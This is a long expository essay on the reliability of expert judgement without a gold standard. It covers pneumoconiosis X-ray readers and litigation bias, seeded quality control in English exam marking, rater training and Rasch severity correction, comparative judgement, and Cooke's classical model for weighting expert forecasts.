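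In *Inter-Reader Variability in the Classification of Pneumoconiosis* (2026), Moyo, Chuturgoon and colleagues gave the same 576 films of Zimbabwean gold miners to three specialists. All three had at least 15 years' experience with the ILO scale, though only one was a certified B reader. They worked separately and compared each film with the standard images. On whether a film was consistent with pneumoconiosis, kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) was 0.52 overall and ranged from 0.46 to 0.68 between pairs of readers. Agreement was worst on category 1, the mildest disease, where kappa was 0.09 to 0.22.

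Readers 1 and 3 disagreed about the presence of disease on about 120 films. On at least 113 of these, Reader 1 saw disease and Reader 3 did not. Random slips would have produced disagreements in both directions, so almost all of these came from a difference in how much abnormality each doctor needed to see before recording disease. The standard images did not remove that difference.

Even long supervision may not eliminate differences between readers. In *Proficiency, Procedures, and "B" Readers*, NIOSH researchers Attfield and Petsonk (2004) recall that Britain's National Coal Board checked its readers for many years by having them reread special batches of films, yet consistent differences remained among highly experienced readers. The researchers conclude that "there is no gold standard for classifying radiographs for pneumoconiosis in any setting".

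Moyo and colleagues still needed a final verdict for each film, so when the three readings fell into different categories, they adopted the B reader's. This was reasonable, but the resulting consensus cannot be used to check whether B readers are accurate, because the B reader's reading settled the disagreements.

### Comparing films with lungs

The closest thing to a test of accuracy is examining the lungs after death. In 1984, Ruckley and colleagues compared coal workers' X-rays with their lung tissue and the dust in it. Attfield and Petsonk cite this among the evidence that ILO readings correlate clearly with dust exposure, lung damage and mortality. The panel's standard is therefore related to actual disease, and readers who learn it are learning more than the habits of a group of radiologists.

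But a correlation does not show that the line between 0/1 and 1/0 is in the right place. If a reader scored every film one step too high, the readings would still correlate with the damage, but every healthy miner who should be scored 0/1 would be scored 1/0 and counted as a positive case.

Comparing X-ray readings with autopsies also tests the film and the reader together. Attfield and Petsonk note that a worker can have clinically important lung disease and still have an X-ray that readers classify as negative. If the scars are too faint to show on the film, even a perfect reader will miss them. To separate the two kinds of error, researchers would have to give several doctors the same films and compare each doctor's readings with the autopsy results. Any difference between the doctors' results would then be due to the doctors rather than the films. The results would still apply mainly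 to people who died and had an autopsy, often long after the X-ray.

### Films from lawyers' files

A reader's bias matters most when someone stands to gain from it. In 2004 Joseph Gitlin and colleagues at Johns Hopkins published a study of chest X-rays that plaintiffs' lawyers had used in asbestos lawsuits. Six other doctors reread 492 of the films, which the lawyers' own B readers had already classified. AuntMinnie's *Study sounds alarm over integrity of expert readers' testimony* reports that the first readers had found abnormalities in the lung tissue in 95.9% of the films, whereas the six doctors found them in 4.5% of their readings.

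The second figure, 4.5%, is a share of 2,952 separate readings, six for each film, though people often repeat it as a share of the films. About 133 of these readings were positive, and they could have fallen on anywhere from 23 to 133 films. The lawyers' readers called about 472 films positive, so at least 339 of those had no positive reading from any of the six.

The researchers argued that the difference was too great to be ordinary disagreement between observers. An editorial in the same journal raised the possibility that money had biased some readers. The six independent doctors were also certified B readers, according to AuntMinnie's *Part I*, a longer article on the dispute. Both sides had therefore passed an exam in applying the ILO scale, so a court could not use certification to choose between them.

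The study also had partisan origins. David Setter, a lawyer who defended companies against asbestos claims, started it with Otha Linton, a co-author who had helped create the B reader programme. AuntMinnie does not report who paid for it. Afzal Ahmed, a B reader in West Virginia, objected that the six consultants disagreed widely among themselves on matters such as film quality. He also wanted them to reread films from their own past work to see whether they over-read too. Other critics attacked the study's design and conclusions in letters to the journal.

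The way the films were chosen also makes the comparison hard to interpret. They came from lawsuits, and people whose X-rays looked clear were unlikely to sue. This selection could produce a large gap even between honest readers. If each reader wrongly called a random 4.5% of healthy films positive, the lawyers' reader would mark 450 out of 10,000 such films, and only those 450 would go to court. Six other readers would then each mark about 4.5% of the 450, while the lawyers' reader had marked all of them.

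This innocent explanation needs some unlikely assumptions. The lawyers would have had to keep only one film in 22, whereas one plaintiffs' lawyer said his firm's readers found asbestos damage in about 15% of cases, or one in seven. Errors are also not purely random, because a blurred film that misleads one doctor is more likely than most to mislead the next. The six should therefore have marked a larger share of the films than usual. Bias among the lawyers' readers probably explains much of the gap, and knowing how many films those readers rejected would help to show how much.

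Such a bias can arise without a bribe or a conscious lie. Leonard Berlin, who co-wrote the editorial, pointed out that a reader who tends to over-read, whether from ignorance or something worse, will become well known to plaintiffs' lawyers and get more work. If certified readers differ as much as the Navy's readers seem to have, a lawyer can get many more positive readings just by choosing whom to hire.

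Employers' lawyers can do the same with readers who rarely see disease, and Attfield and Petsonk warn that readers can be biased in either direction. Gitlin's study could not have detected a bias against finding disease, because it used only films from plaintiffs' lawyers. H. Lane Young, who defends asbestos cases, told AuntMinnie that defence readers mostly agree with the original hospital reports, but he was speaking from his own firm's experience. A fair test would also give independent readers the films that defence experts had called clear.

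### Ten thousand silica claims

A year later a federal judge in Texas, Janis Jack, examined how lawyers had used B readers to build more than 10,000 silicosis claims. Her ruling, *In re Silica Products Liability Litigation* (2005), describes a "phantom epidemic". People in Mississippi filed about 76 silicosis claims in 2001 and about 10,642 in 2002, yet health officials there noticed no rise in the disease.

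Screening companies had X-rayed people in bulk and hired doctors to read the films. One law firm paid its screening company $750 for each person who was diagnosed with disease and signed up as a client, and nothing for anyone else. The doctors knew which disease they were supposed to find, although under ILO guidelines for research, readers should consider only the film. Jack concluded that the doctors were also under pressure to produce positives, since a company could replace a doctor who found too few.

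The readings were suspiciously consistent. Doctors disagree most about profusion, but over 92% of 6,510 readings were either 1/0 or 1/1, the two lowest positive scores, and fewer than 2% were 2/1 or higher. Some clustering is natural, because people with negative readings did not sue and mild disease may be more common than severe disease. But in Zimbabwe, where the miners may have breathed in much more dust, Reader 1 put almost as many films in category 2 as in category 1. One doctor in the Texas case also placed the spots in the lower part of the lungs in all 237 patients. John Parker, who used to run the B reader programme, testified that this was so unlikely "as to not be possible".

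At least 6,000 of the plaintiffs claiming to have silicosis had earlier claimed to have asbestosis. Specialists told the court that they had rarely or never seen both diseases in one patient. Two of the doctors who diagnosed silicosis had let typists decide whether a ticked box on the form meant silicosis or asbestosis.

Jack excluded the testimony of two doctors in the one case over which she had clear authority, and sent 90 other cases back to state courts. She mentioned Gitlin's study but declined to rely on it. She also cited an earlier set of 65 asbestos cases. In 42 of them, court-appointed experts had found no sign of asbestos disease on the X-rays. They therefore saw signs of it in up to 23 cases, or 35%, so Gitlin's figure of 4.5% shouldn't be taken as typical of asbestos claims.

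### Blinded and repeated readings

NIOSH's exam shows how well doctors can match the experts when they want to. Attfield and Petsonk point out that it tests them at a single point in time and doesn't check their later work. NIOSH now has a code of ethics for B readers, which forbids them to accept payment that depends on their findings. But a client could still pay a flat fee and, if unhappy with the findings, take future work elsewhere. Readings for the federal Black Lung Program that look inaccurate may undergo a quality review, but complaints about a particular reader go to state medical boards.

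Blinding deals with the incentive more directly. Young suggested that courts appoint a panel of radiologists who would not know which side had sent a film, with both sides paying into a common fund. This would prevent readers from knowingly favouring a client and stop either side from choosing a sympathetic reader. But it would not remove a bias that a doctor brings to every film.

A court needs more than one reader for that. In the miners' programme, two readers must agree before NIOSH accepts a result, and if they differ, another doctor reads the film. Suppose each reader detects 80% of diseased lungs, wrongly flags 4.5% of healthy ones, and errs independently. Among 10,000 healthy workers, a single reader would wrongly flag 450, but a majority of three readers would wrongly flag only about 60. The majority would also detect about 90% of diseased lungs. Doctors who learned from the same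 pictures won't err independently, so the real gain will be smaller. Attfield and Petsonk add that elaborate procedures can be costly and unfair to the people who need a decision.

Parker recommended checking the individual reader as well, by mixing films known to be positive or negative into each batch. If the reader can't tell which films these are, his answers show how readily he calls a film positive in his ordinary paid work. None of the challenged doctors in the silica cases had worked under such a check, and Jack thought this was obviously because it would have reduced the number of positive diagnoses. But Parker's "known" films are those many other readers have agreed on, so the check can expose a doctor who departs from the experts when a client is paying, but not a mistake that the experts share.

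## Examiners trained on pre-marked scripts

English school exams already use the check that Parker recommended for X-ray readers. Exam boards mix answers whose marks they have agreed in advance into an examiner's ordinary work, and an examiner whose marks differ too much from those may have to stop marking. According to Ofqual (2025), the regulator of exams in England, more than 1.3 million students took GCSEs, usually at 16, or AS and A levels, usually at 17 or 18, in 2025. They produced over 17 million scripts (a script is one candidate's answers to one paper), which examiners marked under about 73,000 contracts.

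The boards use the judgement of senior examiners as their reference standard because no instrument measures how good an essay is and no later event reveals it. If a student goes on to do well at university, for example, that is evidence about the student rather than the essay.

### How boards train and monitor markers

Before marking begins, senior examiners choose sample scripts and settle a mark for each, using a mark scheme that sets out what earns credit. Markers study some of these scripts and practise on others. They can mark candidates' work only after their marks on a further set come close enough to the settled ones. The boards train all examiners to the same mark scheme to make them consistent (Ofqual, 2026). Psychiatrists who rate chatbot replies hold a calibration session for much the same reason.

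Much of the marking happens on screen, and the boards usually send out single questions instead of whole scripts. *Marking consistency metrics* (Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira), which the regulator published in November 2018, describes how the boards check the marking. Typically, about 5% of the answers an examiner receives are seeds, which senior examiners have already marked. The examiner doesn't know which answers are seeds and can't see the senior examiners' mark. If the examiner's mark differs from it by more than a set tolerance, the board may give the examiner guidance, retrain them or stop them from marking.

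Seeds catch large errors faster than small ones. At a rate of 5%, an examiner meets about five seeds in every 100 answers. If half of an examiner's marks fall outside the tolerance, the chance of passing all five seeds is about 3%. If a tenth fall outside, the chance is 59%. If the tolerance on an essay is two marks, an examiner who always marks two too low will pass every seed, unless the board also checks the direction of the errors.

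Some boards also have two examiners mark the same long answer without seeing each other's marks. In one version, the candidate receives the higher mark unless the marks differ by more than the tolerance. In another, the second examiner is senior and their mark stands.

### What makes a mark definitive

The boards call the settled mark of a seed the "definitive" mark. One or more senior examiners usually decide it, often including the Principal Examiner for the paper, but nobody formally records who took part. The definitive mark counts towards the candidate's result whatever other examiners think of the answer.

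The definitive mark is a convention. Rhead and colleagues accept that an answer may have more than one legitimate mark, but the boards' systems store only one. The regulator, Ofqual (2019), wrote that when a student asks for a review, boards "should not change one legitimate mark for another legitimate mark". An examiner's mark can therefore differ from the definitive mark without being a mistake.

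*A study of hard-to-mark responses* describes four reasons why markers disagree. An examiner may break the procedure, for example by not marking every page, or may misread an answer. In both cases, more care would have produced the correct mark. But two careful examiners can also reach different marks, because they lack the evidence to tell what a candidate meant or because the standard leaves room for different views of what deserves credit. A seed shows only how far an examiner's mark is from the definitive mark, not which of these reasons caused the difference.

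The senior examiners may also be wrong. Suppose they gave an essay 17 and most other examiners give it 14. Rhead and colleagues accept that the definitive mark may be at fault in such cases, but the senior examiners may equally have noticed something the others missed. It is impossible to tell which from the marks alone. At a smoke school, the meter reading would show who was right, but an exam has no such check, and the board's monitoring counts the 14s as errors.

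### The chance of receiving the definitive grade

Rhead and colleagues used the boards' monitoring data from summer 2017 to estimate how often a candidate gets the grade that the definitive marks would have produced. They had 16.4 million pairs of marks from 453 papers in 19 subjects, nearly all of them from seeds. For each question they calculated the average difference between the examiner's mark and the definitive mark, and the variance of that difference. They then added these up:

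average error on a paper = sum of the average errors on its questions

variance of the error on a paper = sum of the variances on its questions

They assumed that the errors follow a bell curve, calculated how likely a candidate with each possible mark was to land on the wrong side of a grade boundary, and averaged these probabilities over the marks candidates actually received.

In a hypothetical exam, each grade is 10 marks wide, and marking errors have a standard deviation of 4 marks and no bias. A candidate whose true mark is in the middle of a grade has a 79% chance of receiving that grade, but a candidate one mark above the lower boundary has a 59% chance. If candidates are spread evenly, the average chance is 68%. With the same marking and grades 20 marks wide, it would be 84%. The estimates therefore depend on the design of the exam as well as on the examiners.

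The table shows some of the results. In the last column, the economics and history figures are Sherwood's readings of Ofqual's chart, from *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. Does this matter?*, and the English language figure comes from FE Week's *GCSE re-sits*.

| Subject | Average chance of the definitive grade on one paper | Chance for a whole qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 88% | 96% |
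| Economics | 58% | about 74% |
| English language | 52% | about 61% |
| History | 51% | about 56% |
| English language and literature | 45% | 52% |

Mathematics has much higher figures than the other subjects mainly because most of its questions carry few marks and have an objectively correct answer. An essay carries many marks, and examiners can legitimately disagree about how to apply the mark scheme to it. The researchers also assumed that computers mark multiple-choice questions perfectly, which raises the figures for papers that contain them.

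Grades for whole qualifications are more likely to be right than grades for single papers because some of the marking errors cancel out. If the invented exam had two such papers, each grade would be 20 marks wide, but the standard deviation of the marking error would rise only from 4 to 5.7 marks, and the average chance of getting the right grade would go up from 68% to 77%. This holds only if errors on different questions are unrelated, which is plausible when different people mark them. If one severe examiner marked everything a candidate wrote, the errors would add up instead.

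Most of the disagreements are small. The chance of receiving either the definitive grade or the one next to it was above 95% in every qualification. On six-mark questions, examiners in England matched the definitive mark about as often as examiners in other countries, where studies reported exact agreement of 46% to 75%. The rate in England barely changed between 2013 and 2017.

All these figures also depend on which answers the senior examiners chose as seeds. The estimates are too high if they mostly picked easy ones, and too low if they picked many awkward ones to test whether examiners understood the mark scheme. One experienced examiner, commenting under Sherwood's article, wrote that disagreement over seeds is common and is partly what seeds are for.

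Sherwood, a consultant who campaigns for changes to grading, weighted the figures by the number of candidates in each subject and concluded that about one grade in four is wrong, meaning that a senior examiner would have awarded a different one. He concedes that a right grade is hard to define and that several marks may be legitimate for one script, so his figure measures how much grades depend on who marks the script. It may understate this, because the study treats the definitive mark as fixed and only the other examiner's mark varies. Sherwood nevertheless describes the 74% for economics as the share of scripts to which two examiners would give the same grade. In the invented exam, an ordinary examiner would match the definitive grade 68% of the time, but two ordinary examiners would match each other only 57% of the time.

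### Reviews and resits

Newer estimates of this kind are hard to find. SecEd's *Exam marking consistency* criticises the regulator for publishing 22 data tables about reviews of marking in summer 2024 with nothing on how reliable the grades are. Ofqual's *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level* (2025) shows that schools challenged 4.6% of the 6.5 million grades from summer 2025, and that the boards changed 1.1%. Tes' *How many exam grades contain marking errors?* calculates that reviewers found an error in 38.8% of the papers and other components they looked at.

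Neither the 1.1% nor the 38.8% measures how often a second examiner would have disagreed, because schools choose which grades to challenge. At GCSE they most often challenged a grade 3, which is one short of the grade 4 that many courses and jobs require. Choosing grades this way probably also explains why almost every changed grade went up, even though about 30% of the changes to GCSE marks were reductions. If a student has just missed a boundary, one extra mark can raise their grade, but losing a mark rarely lowers it.

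Reviewers must also leave legitimate marks unchanged. On one widely taken GCSE English language paper, reviews changed the mark in only 17% of cases. On a GCSE economics paper from the same board, they changed it in 76%, although there were only 235 reviews. The 2018 study found marking more reliable in economics than in English, so these rates don't measure agreement between examiners. Reviewers of English essays probably let many marks stand that they would not have given themselves.

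The Observer's *Nearly 40,000 pupils forced to resit GCSE English* blamed the resits on who had marked the papers. A Vietnamese report on the article, Dân trí's *Gần 40.000 học sinh Anh đối mặt nguy cơ thi lại*, gives the chance that an ordinary and a senior examiner disagree as 39% in English and 4% in mathematics. These match the 2018 estimates, so the headline appears to apply old figures to a later year's results and is not new evidence about marking. It also applies an average over all grades to pupils with a grade 3. FE Week made a similar calculation for students who were already resitting, and assumed that the errors run equally in both directions. If so, a senior examiner would have given about as many of the students with a grade 3 a 2 as a 4.

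### What training changes in a marker

Seeds show how far trained examiners are from the standard, but not how much training changed their marking. *Using FACETS to model rater training effects* (Cushing Weigle, 1998) compared eight experienced and eight new raters before and after they trained for an English placement exam at the University of California, Los Angeles. The raters scored overlapping subsets of 60 essays. Before training, the new raters tended to be harsher and less consistent than the experienced ones. Training narrowed the gap between the groups and made most raters more consistent in their own scoring, but some were still significantly harsher than others. Cushing Weigle concluded that training is better at making a rater's scores predictable than at making different raters give the same score.

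Other studies mostly agree with this. Eckes cites two more in which differences in severity survived training, and one in which they lasted for three years. Davis (2014) reports that essay raters tend to become more self-consistent with experience, but not necessarily more like one another. But *Using Multifaceted Rasch Analysis to Explore the Impact of Rater Expertise* notes that extremely harsh or lenient raters often benefit most from training, which would bring raters closer together. Part of that apparent benefit may not come from training, because some raters look extreme in the first round partly by chance and would look less extreme in the second round anyway.

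Cushing Weigle's before-and-after design also can't separate the effect of the training from that of rating more essays. Researchers have tested this more directly in a neighbouring field, the appraisal of people at work. *Beyond rating accuracy* (2024) explains that frame-of-reference training, now the most favoured method, began in 1981 as an alternative to warning raters about common errors. The trainer gives raters a standard for each aspect of performance so that they share the same idea of good work. Exam boards train markers in a very similar way, with a mark scheme and sample scripts.

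Woehr and Huffcutt (1994), in *Rater training for performance appraisal*, combined earlier studies of frame-of-reference training and three other methods. They looked at effects on several outcomes, including accuracy, leniency and halo, the tendency to let one strong impression influence every other rating. Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, repeated the analysis with more than four times as many studies and concluded that frame-of-reference training makes ratings more accurate.

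Researchers in this field usually measure accuracy as closeness to target scores that experts have set. Even by that measure, training can make raters agree more without making them more accurate. McCusker and Hauenstein (2017), in *Rater training*, compared the separate parts of frame-of-reference training with a stricter control group than earlier studies had used. Making repeated practice ratings improved accuracy, and feedback on those ratings improved it further. The teaching content made raters agree with each other more but did not improve their accuracy any further. If exam markers respond in the same way, a board could raise agreement by explaining the mark scheme at greater length without bringing markers any closer to the definitive marks.

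Training doesn't always work. Maniar, in *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training, then had them assess trainees' stitching and knot-tying. The training had no significant effect, though a trial of this size could easily miss a modest one. Long experience may not be essential. Meadows and Billington (2010), in *The effect of marker background and training on the quality of marking*, compared experienced GCSE English examiners with trainee teachers and undergraduates, and found the groups equally accurate overall. The undergraduates were less consistent than the examiners, but some of them marked as well as the best.

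### Correcting for a severe marker

A marker who is harsh in a steady way does less damage than an erratic one, because a statistician can estimate the harshness and remove it. The usual tool is the many-facet Rasch model. *The Analysis of Rater Effects* credits Linacre with extending this kind of model to include the student, the task and the rater together. It treats a mark as a series of steps, and for each step gives the log-odds of receiving mark k instead of the mark below it:

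ln(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = ability − difficulty − severity − threshold(k)

Ability describes the candidate, difficulty describes the task and severity describes the marker. The threshold allows some steps on the mark scale to be harder to reach than others. Log-odds of 0 mean the two marks are equally likely, and log-odds of 1 mean the higher one is about 2.7 times as likely.

Suppose examiners mark essays from 0 to 3, the thresholds are −1.5, 0 and 1.5, and the task has a difficulty of 0. A candidate with an ability of 1 gets either an average marker, with a severity of 0, or a harsh one, with a severity of 1. For the step from 1 mark to 2, the log-odds are 1 − 0 − 0 − 0 = 1 with the average marker and 1 − 0 − 1 − 0 = 0 with the harsh one. Repeating this for every step gives the following chances of each mark.

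| Marker | 0 marks | 1 mark | 2 marks | 3 marks | Average mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average (severity 0) | 2% | 18% | 50% | 30% | 2.1 |
| Harsh (severity 1) | 9% | 41% | 41% | 9% | 1.5 |

The statistician corrects a result by working backwards from the score to the candidate's ability, then estimating what the average marker would have given. Suppose Ann writes several essays of this kind for the harsh marker and averages 1.5, while Ben writes the same number for the average marker and averages 1.8. An average of 1.5 from the harsh marker corresponds to an ability of 1, and a candidate of that ability would get about 2.1 from the average marker. The correction therefore puts Ann ahead, although Ben's raw average is higher.

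The model can distinguish a harsh marker from one who happened to receive weak candidates only if markers have some scripts in common, which seeds conveniently provide. It also assumes that a marker's severity stays the same from script to script. Someone who is harsh only on unconventional essays would have an average severity that is too high for most scripts and too low for the unconventional ones. Severity is also relative, so if the model sets the average marker at 0 and all the markers are too harsh, it does not correct for the harshness they share.

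Exam boards can also reduce the effect of severity without estimating it, by sending a candidate's answers to different markers. If a marker's severity typically shifts a mark by 5%, one marker grading all eight equally weighted answers typically shifts the whole result by 5%, while eight markers grading one answer each typically shift it by about 1.8%.

### Comparing scripts instead of marking them

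Comparative judgement is a way of assessing essays in which severity should not matter at all. The judge reads two scripts and decides which is better, without giving either a mark. The method goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who proposed it in the 1920s for measuring things like attitudes that have no physical scale. A harsh judge who undervalues both scripts by the same amount will still put them in the right order. In the form most often used for essays, the model is:

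ln(chance that A wins / chance that B wins) = quality of A − quality of B

A script that is 1 unit better wins about 73% of the time, and one that is 2 units better wins about 88%. Judges don't need to see every pair. A hundred scripts form 4,950 pairs, but 500 comparisons are enough for each script to appear ten times. A computer then finds the quality values that best fit the wins and losses. AI developers use the same kind of pairwise choices to grade the outputs of language models.

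Alastair Pollitt, a British assessment researcher, developed an adaptive version in which the computer pairs scripts that seem close in quality based on the results so far. The outcomes of these comparisons are the hardest to predict, so they should be the most informative. Pollitt and others reported very high reliability for this method, often well above that of ordinary marking.

Part of that advantage comes from using more judgements. Each script's position is based on many comparisons by several judges, while in ordinary marking a script often gets one mark per question. In the earlier essay example, a single mark had an intraclass correlation of 0.67. The average of five examiners' marks would have reached 1 / (1 + 0.5 / 5), or 0.91, without any change of method. A fair test would give both methods the same amount of the judges' time.

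Tom Bramley, a researcher at Cambridge Assessment, made a more serious criticism. Studies of comparative judgement usually report a coefficient called scale separation reliability:

reliability = (variance of the estimated qualities − average error variance) / variance of the estimated qualities

Bramley showed in simulations that adaptive pairing can inflate this reliability coefficient. The coefficient could be high even when the simulated judges chose at random, which made the true reliability zero.

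If judges compare 16 equally good essays by tossing a coin, eight essays win the first round by luck. The computer then pairs winners with winners. An essay that wins again has beaten an opponent that already looked good, so the model moves it further up, while an essay that loses twice moves further down. After a few rounds the estimates are widely spread, even though the essays are equally good. The formula counts most of this spread as real differences in quality because it doesn't account for the effect of earlier luck on later pairings.

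Random pairing avoids this problem but needs more comparisons to place the scripts precisely. Researchers can also have two separate groups of judges compare the same scripts and check how closely the resulting scales match. Judges who chose at random would fail this test because the two groups' scales would not match. But two groups that both prefer long essays or neat handwriting would pass it easily, because comparing scripts in pairs cancels only the severity that a judge applies equally to both scripts.

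## Experts tested on questions with known answers

An exam board can test a marker only against other examiners' opinions. Scientists and engineers are easier to test because, even when nobody has measured the quantity they are asked about, people have usually measured many others in the same field. In the late 1980s the mathematician Roger Cooke used this to develop the classical model of structured expert judgement. An analyst asks a panel of experts about the unknown quantities and also asks them test questions from the same field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. The analyst then weights each expert's opinion according to their results on the test questions.

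Clients have used the model for nuclear safety, melting ice sheets and the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives a test question from a panel on food-borne illness at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention: how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested positive for salmonella in 2016? The answer was 200. Few people would know the figure, but someone who knows the field should be able to give a sensible range.

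### Scoring the ranges

For every question, each expert gives three values. An answer of 80, 250 and 900 means the expert sees a 5% chance that the true number is 80 or lower, a 50% chance that it is 250 or lower, and a 95% chance that it is 900 or lower. The three values create four intervals, which should contain the true number 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time, or 1, 9, 9 and 1 times over 20 test questions.

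The calibration score measures how far the actual counts depart from these. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, gives the statistic behind it:

statistic = 2N × sum over the four intervals of s × ln(s / p)

N is the number of test questions, s is the share of true values that fell in an interval, and p is the share that should have. If there are 20 questions and five true values fall in each of the four intervals, every s is 0.25. Each outer interval contributes 0.25 × ln(0.25 / 0.05) = 0.402, and each inner one contributes 0.25 × ln(0.25 / 0.45) = −0.147. The four add up to 0.511, and multiplying by 2N, or 40, gives 20.4.

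The calibration score is the p-value of this statistic, the chance that an expert whose stated probabilities were right would do at least this badly. The analyst calculates it from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. A statistic of 20.4 gives a score of about 0.00014. The table shows this and four other invented results on 20 questions.

| True values in the four intervals | What the expert did | Statistic | Calibration score |
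|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | Gave accurate probabilities | 0 | 1 |
| 2, 8, 8, 2 | Gave slightly narrow ranges | 1.8 | 0.62 |
| 0, 10, 10, 0 | Gave ranges that were too wide | 4.2 | 0.24 |
| 0, 2, 16, 2 | Mostly guessed too low | 15.2 | 0.002 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | Gave far too narrow ranges | 20.4 | 0.00014 |

The last row shows how overconfidence appears in this model. The expert was 90% sure that each true value lay between the lowest and highest of the three numbers, but half of the true values lay outside that range.

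The score measures probability calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often things turn out to be true. It ignores how far a true value fell outside an expert's range. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, defend this by arguing that an error in a count of bacteria can't be added to an error in micrograms of nitrogen per litre.

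Most studies have fewer than 20 test questions, and with only 10 the score does a poor job of separating well-calibrated experts from poorly calibrated ones. If the counts are 2, 3, 3 and 2, four of the ten answers fell outside the expert's 90% ranges, yet the score is 0.10, which would pass a conventional test at the 5% level. The same proportions on 20 questions would score 0.006. The chi-square distribution is also only a rough approximation for so few questions.

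### Information and weights

An expert can avoid overconfidence by giving ranges so wide that they are useless, as in the third row of the table. The classical model therefore has a second score, for information, which rewards narrow ranges. For each question, the analyst takes the span that covers all the experts' values and the true value if it is known, and usually extends it by 10% at each end. With the usual assumption that every value in this span starts out equally likely, the information in an expert's answer is:

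information = sum over the four intervals of p × ln(p / r)

Here r is the share of the span that an interval takes up. If the span runs from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 2 × 0.05 × ln(0.05 / 0.4) + 2 × 0.45 × ln(0.45 / 0.1) = 1.15. One who answers 20, 50 and 80 scores 0.23. The true value affects the score only if it widens the span, so an expert can score highly for information and be wrong every time.

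The analyst averages the information score over the questions and multiplies it by the calibration score to get the expert's weight. If the expert with counts of 5, 5, 5 and 5 has an average information score of 1.15, the weight is 0.00014 × 1.15, or about 0.00016. An expert with counts of 2, 8, 8 and 2 whose average information score is 0.23 has a weight of 0.14, nearly 900 times as much. Calibration scores can differ by factors of thousands and information scores rarely do, so the weight depends mostly on calibration. The information score mainly separates experts who are about equally well calibrated.

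Experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff get no weight. The analyst sets the cutoff to maximize the combined panel's score on the test questions. This often removes experts who did reasonably well, and sometimes leaves only one.

The analyst then averages the experts' probability distributions rather than their numbers. If one expert is 90% sure that a value lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11, averaging their numbers gives a range from 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging the distributions leaves substantial probability on both of the original ranges. In the salmonella question, where the true value was 200, the 48 experts' middle values averaged 533. The middle values of the combined distributions were close to 200, with or without performance weights.

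### How experts do on the test

Most experts do badly when tested on questions with known answers. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, report that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate. Rongen, Nane and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment*, examined 530 experts from 49 studies and found that 27% had a calibration score above 0.05. On four other measures of calibration, between 17% and 62% of the experts passed, depending on the measure and on the curve that the researchers drew through each expert's values. The measures that the most experts passed are the least sensitive to true values far out in the tails of an expert's distribution, where overconfidence shows up.

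Experts' reputations seem to be a poor guide to who will pass such tests. In a few studies that Cooke and the risk analyst Willy Aspinall reviewed, panel members rated each other, and their rankings correlated negatively with the measured results. This is worrying for researchers who identify skilled professionals by asking their colleagues, though the evidence is thin.

The test questions must also come from the experts' own field. In an early study, Cooke, Mendel and Thijs gave experienced and inexperienced experts both questions from their field and general-knowledge questions. The two groups did about equally well on the general-knowledge questions, but the experienced experts did much better on the questions from their field.

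### Clemen's two questions

Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether the weights encourage experts to report their beliefs honestly on each question, and how well the method performs on questions that were not used to set the weights.

The first worry arises because the calibration score is calculated from a whole set of answers, so errors on some can offset errors on others. An expert could give extremely wide ranges on 18 of 20 questions, with the middle value far too low on nine and far too high on nine, and then give one range that is obviously too high and one that is obviously too low. One true value would fall below its range, nine between the bottom and the middle value, nine between the middle value and the top, and one above its range. This split would earn a perfect calibration score, even if the expert knew nothing about the subject. An analyst would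 notice answers like these, but might miss subtler adjustments.

The usual way to encourage honesty on every question is to score each answer separately and add up the scores. Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, argued that this can give a poorly calibrated forecaster a better score than a perfectly calibrated one. In his example, two forecasters each give the probability of rain for 1,000 days, and both say 5% on 100 days, 15% on another 100, and so on up to 95%. The first is perfectly calibrated, as it rains on exactly the stated share of days in each group. For the second, it never rains on days with a forecast below 50% and always rains on the others. A standard rule that scores each day separately gives the first forecaster 0.665 and the second 0.835.

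Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella would be right to prefer the second forecaster, who is never wrong about whether rain is more likely than not. The example shows that calibration is only one part of good judgement. Cooke's model rewards honesty, because experts can maximise their expected score over many questions only by saying what they really believe. But *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (2024) treats rewarding honesty and rewarding quality as separate aims.

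### Predicting results on other test questions

To answer his second question, Clemen removed one test question at a time, calculated the weights from the rest, and used those weights to predict the answer to the removed question. The weighted panel beat a panel with equal weights in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be luck.

Cooke objected that this procedure is biased against weighting, because removing a question that an expert answered well lowers that expert's weight just before the test on that question. Colson and Cooke illustrate this with two experts, one who gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and one who gives it 20%. After five heads and five tails, both deserve equal weight, and together they give tails a 50% chance. If the tester removes one tail, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and their combined chance of tails falls to 32%. Removing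 a head likewise lowers their combined chance of heads to 32%. Over all ten tosses, the pair's likelihood score falls to about 1% of what it would be with equal weights.

This example is close to the worst case, because heads and tails balance exactly, so removing any result leaves a majority of the opposite one. With six heads and four tails, the same calculation leaves about 31% of the original score. So the objection explains why Clemen's method might understate the benefit of weights, but it doesn't show by how much.

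Cooke preferred to split the questions in half, set the experts' weights using one half and test them on the other, then swap the halves. He did this for 13 studies with at least 16 questions each. The weighted panel won 20 of the 26 comparisons, and he put the probability of that many wins by chance at 0.0012. But the two comparisons from each study use the same experts, so they are not independent. The weighted panel won both comparisons in nine studies, lost both in two and split the other two. Leaving out the two ties, the probability of winning at least nine of 11 studies by chance is about 0.03, which is still evidence for the weights but much weaker.

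Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng later also left out one question at a time. They found a significant advantage for weighting across 28 studies, but not when they extended the analysis to 40. Colson and Cooke note that some of Lin and Cheng's figures differ greatly from those of the standard software. Justin Eggstaff and colleagues tried every possible split of the questions and found that weighting did better in 45 of 62 studies.

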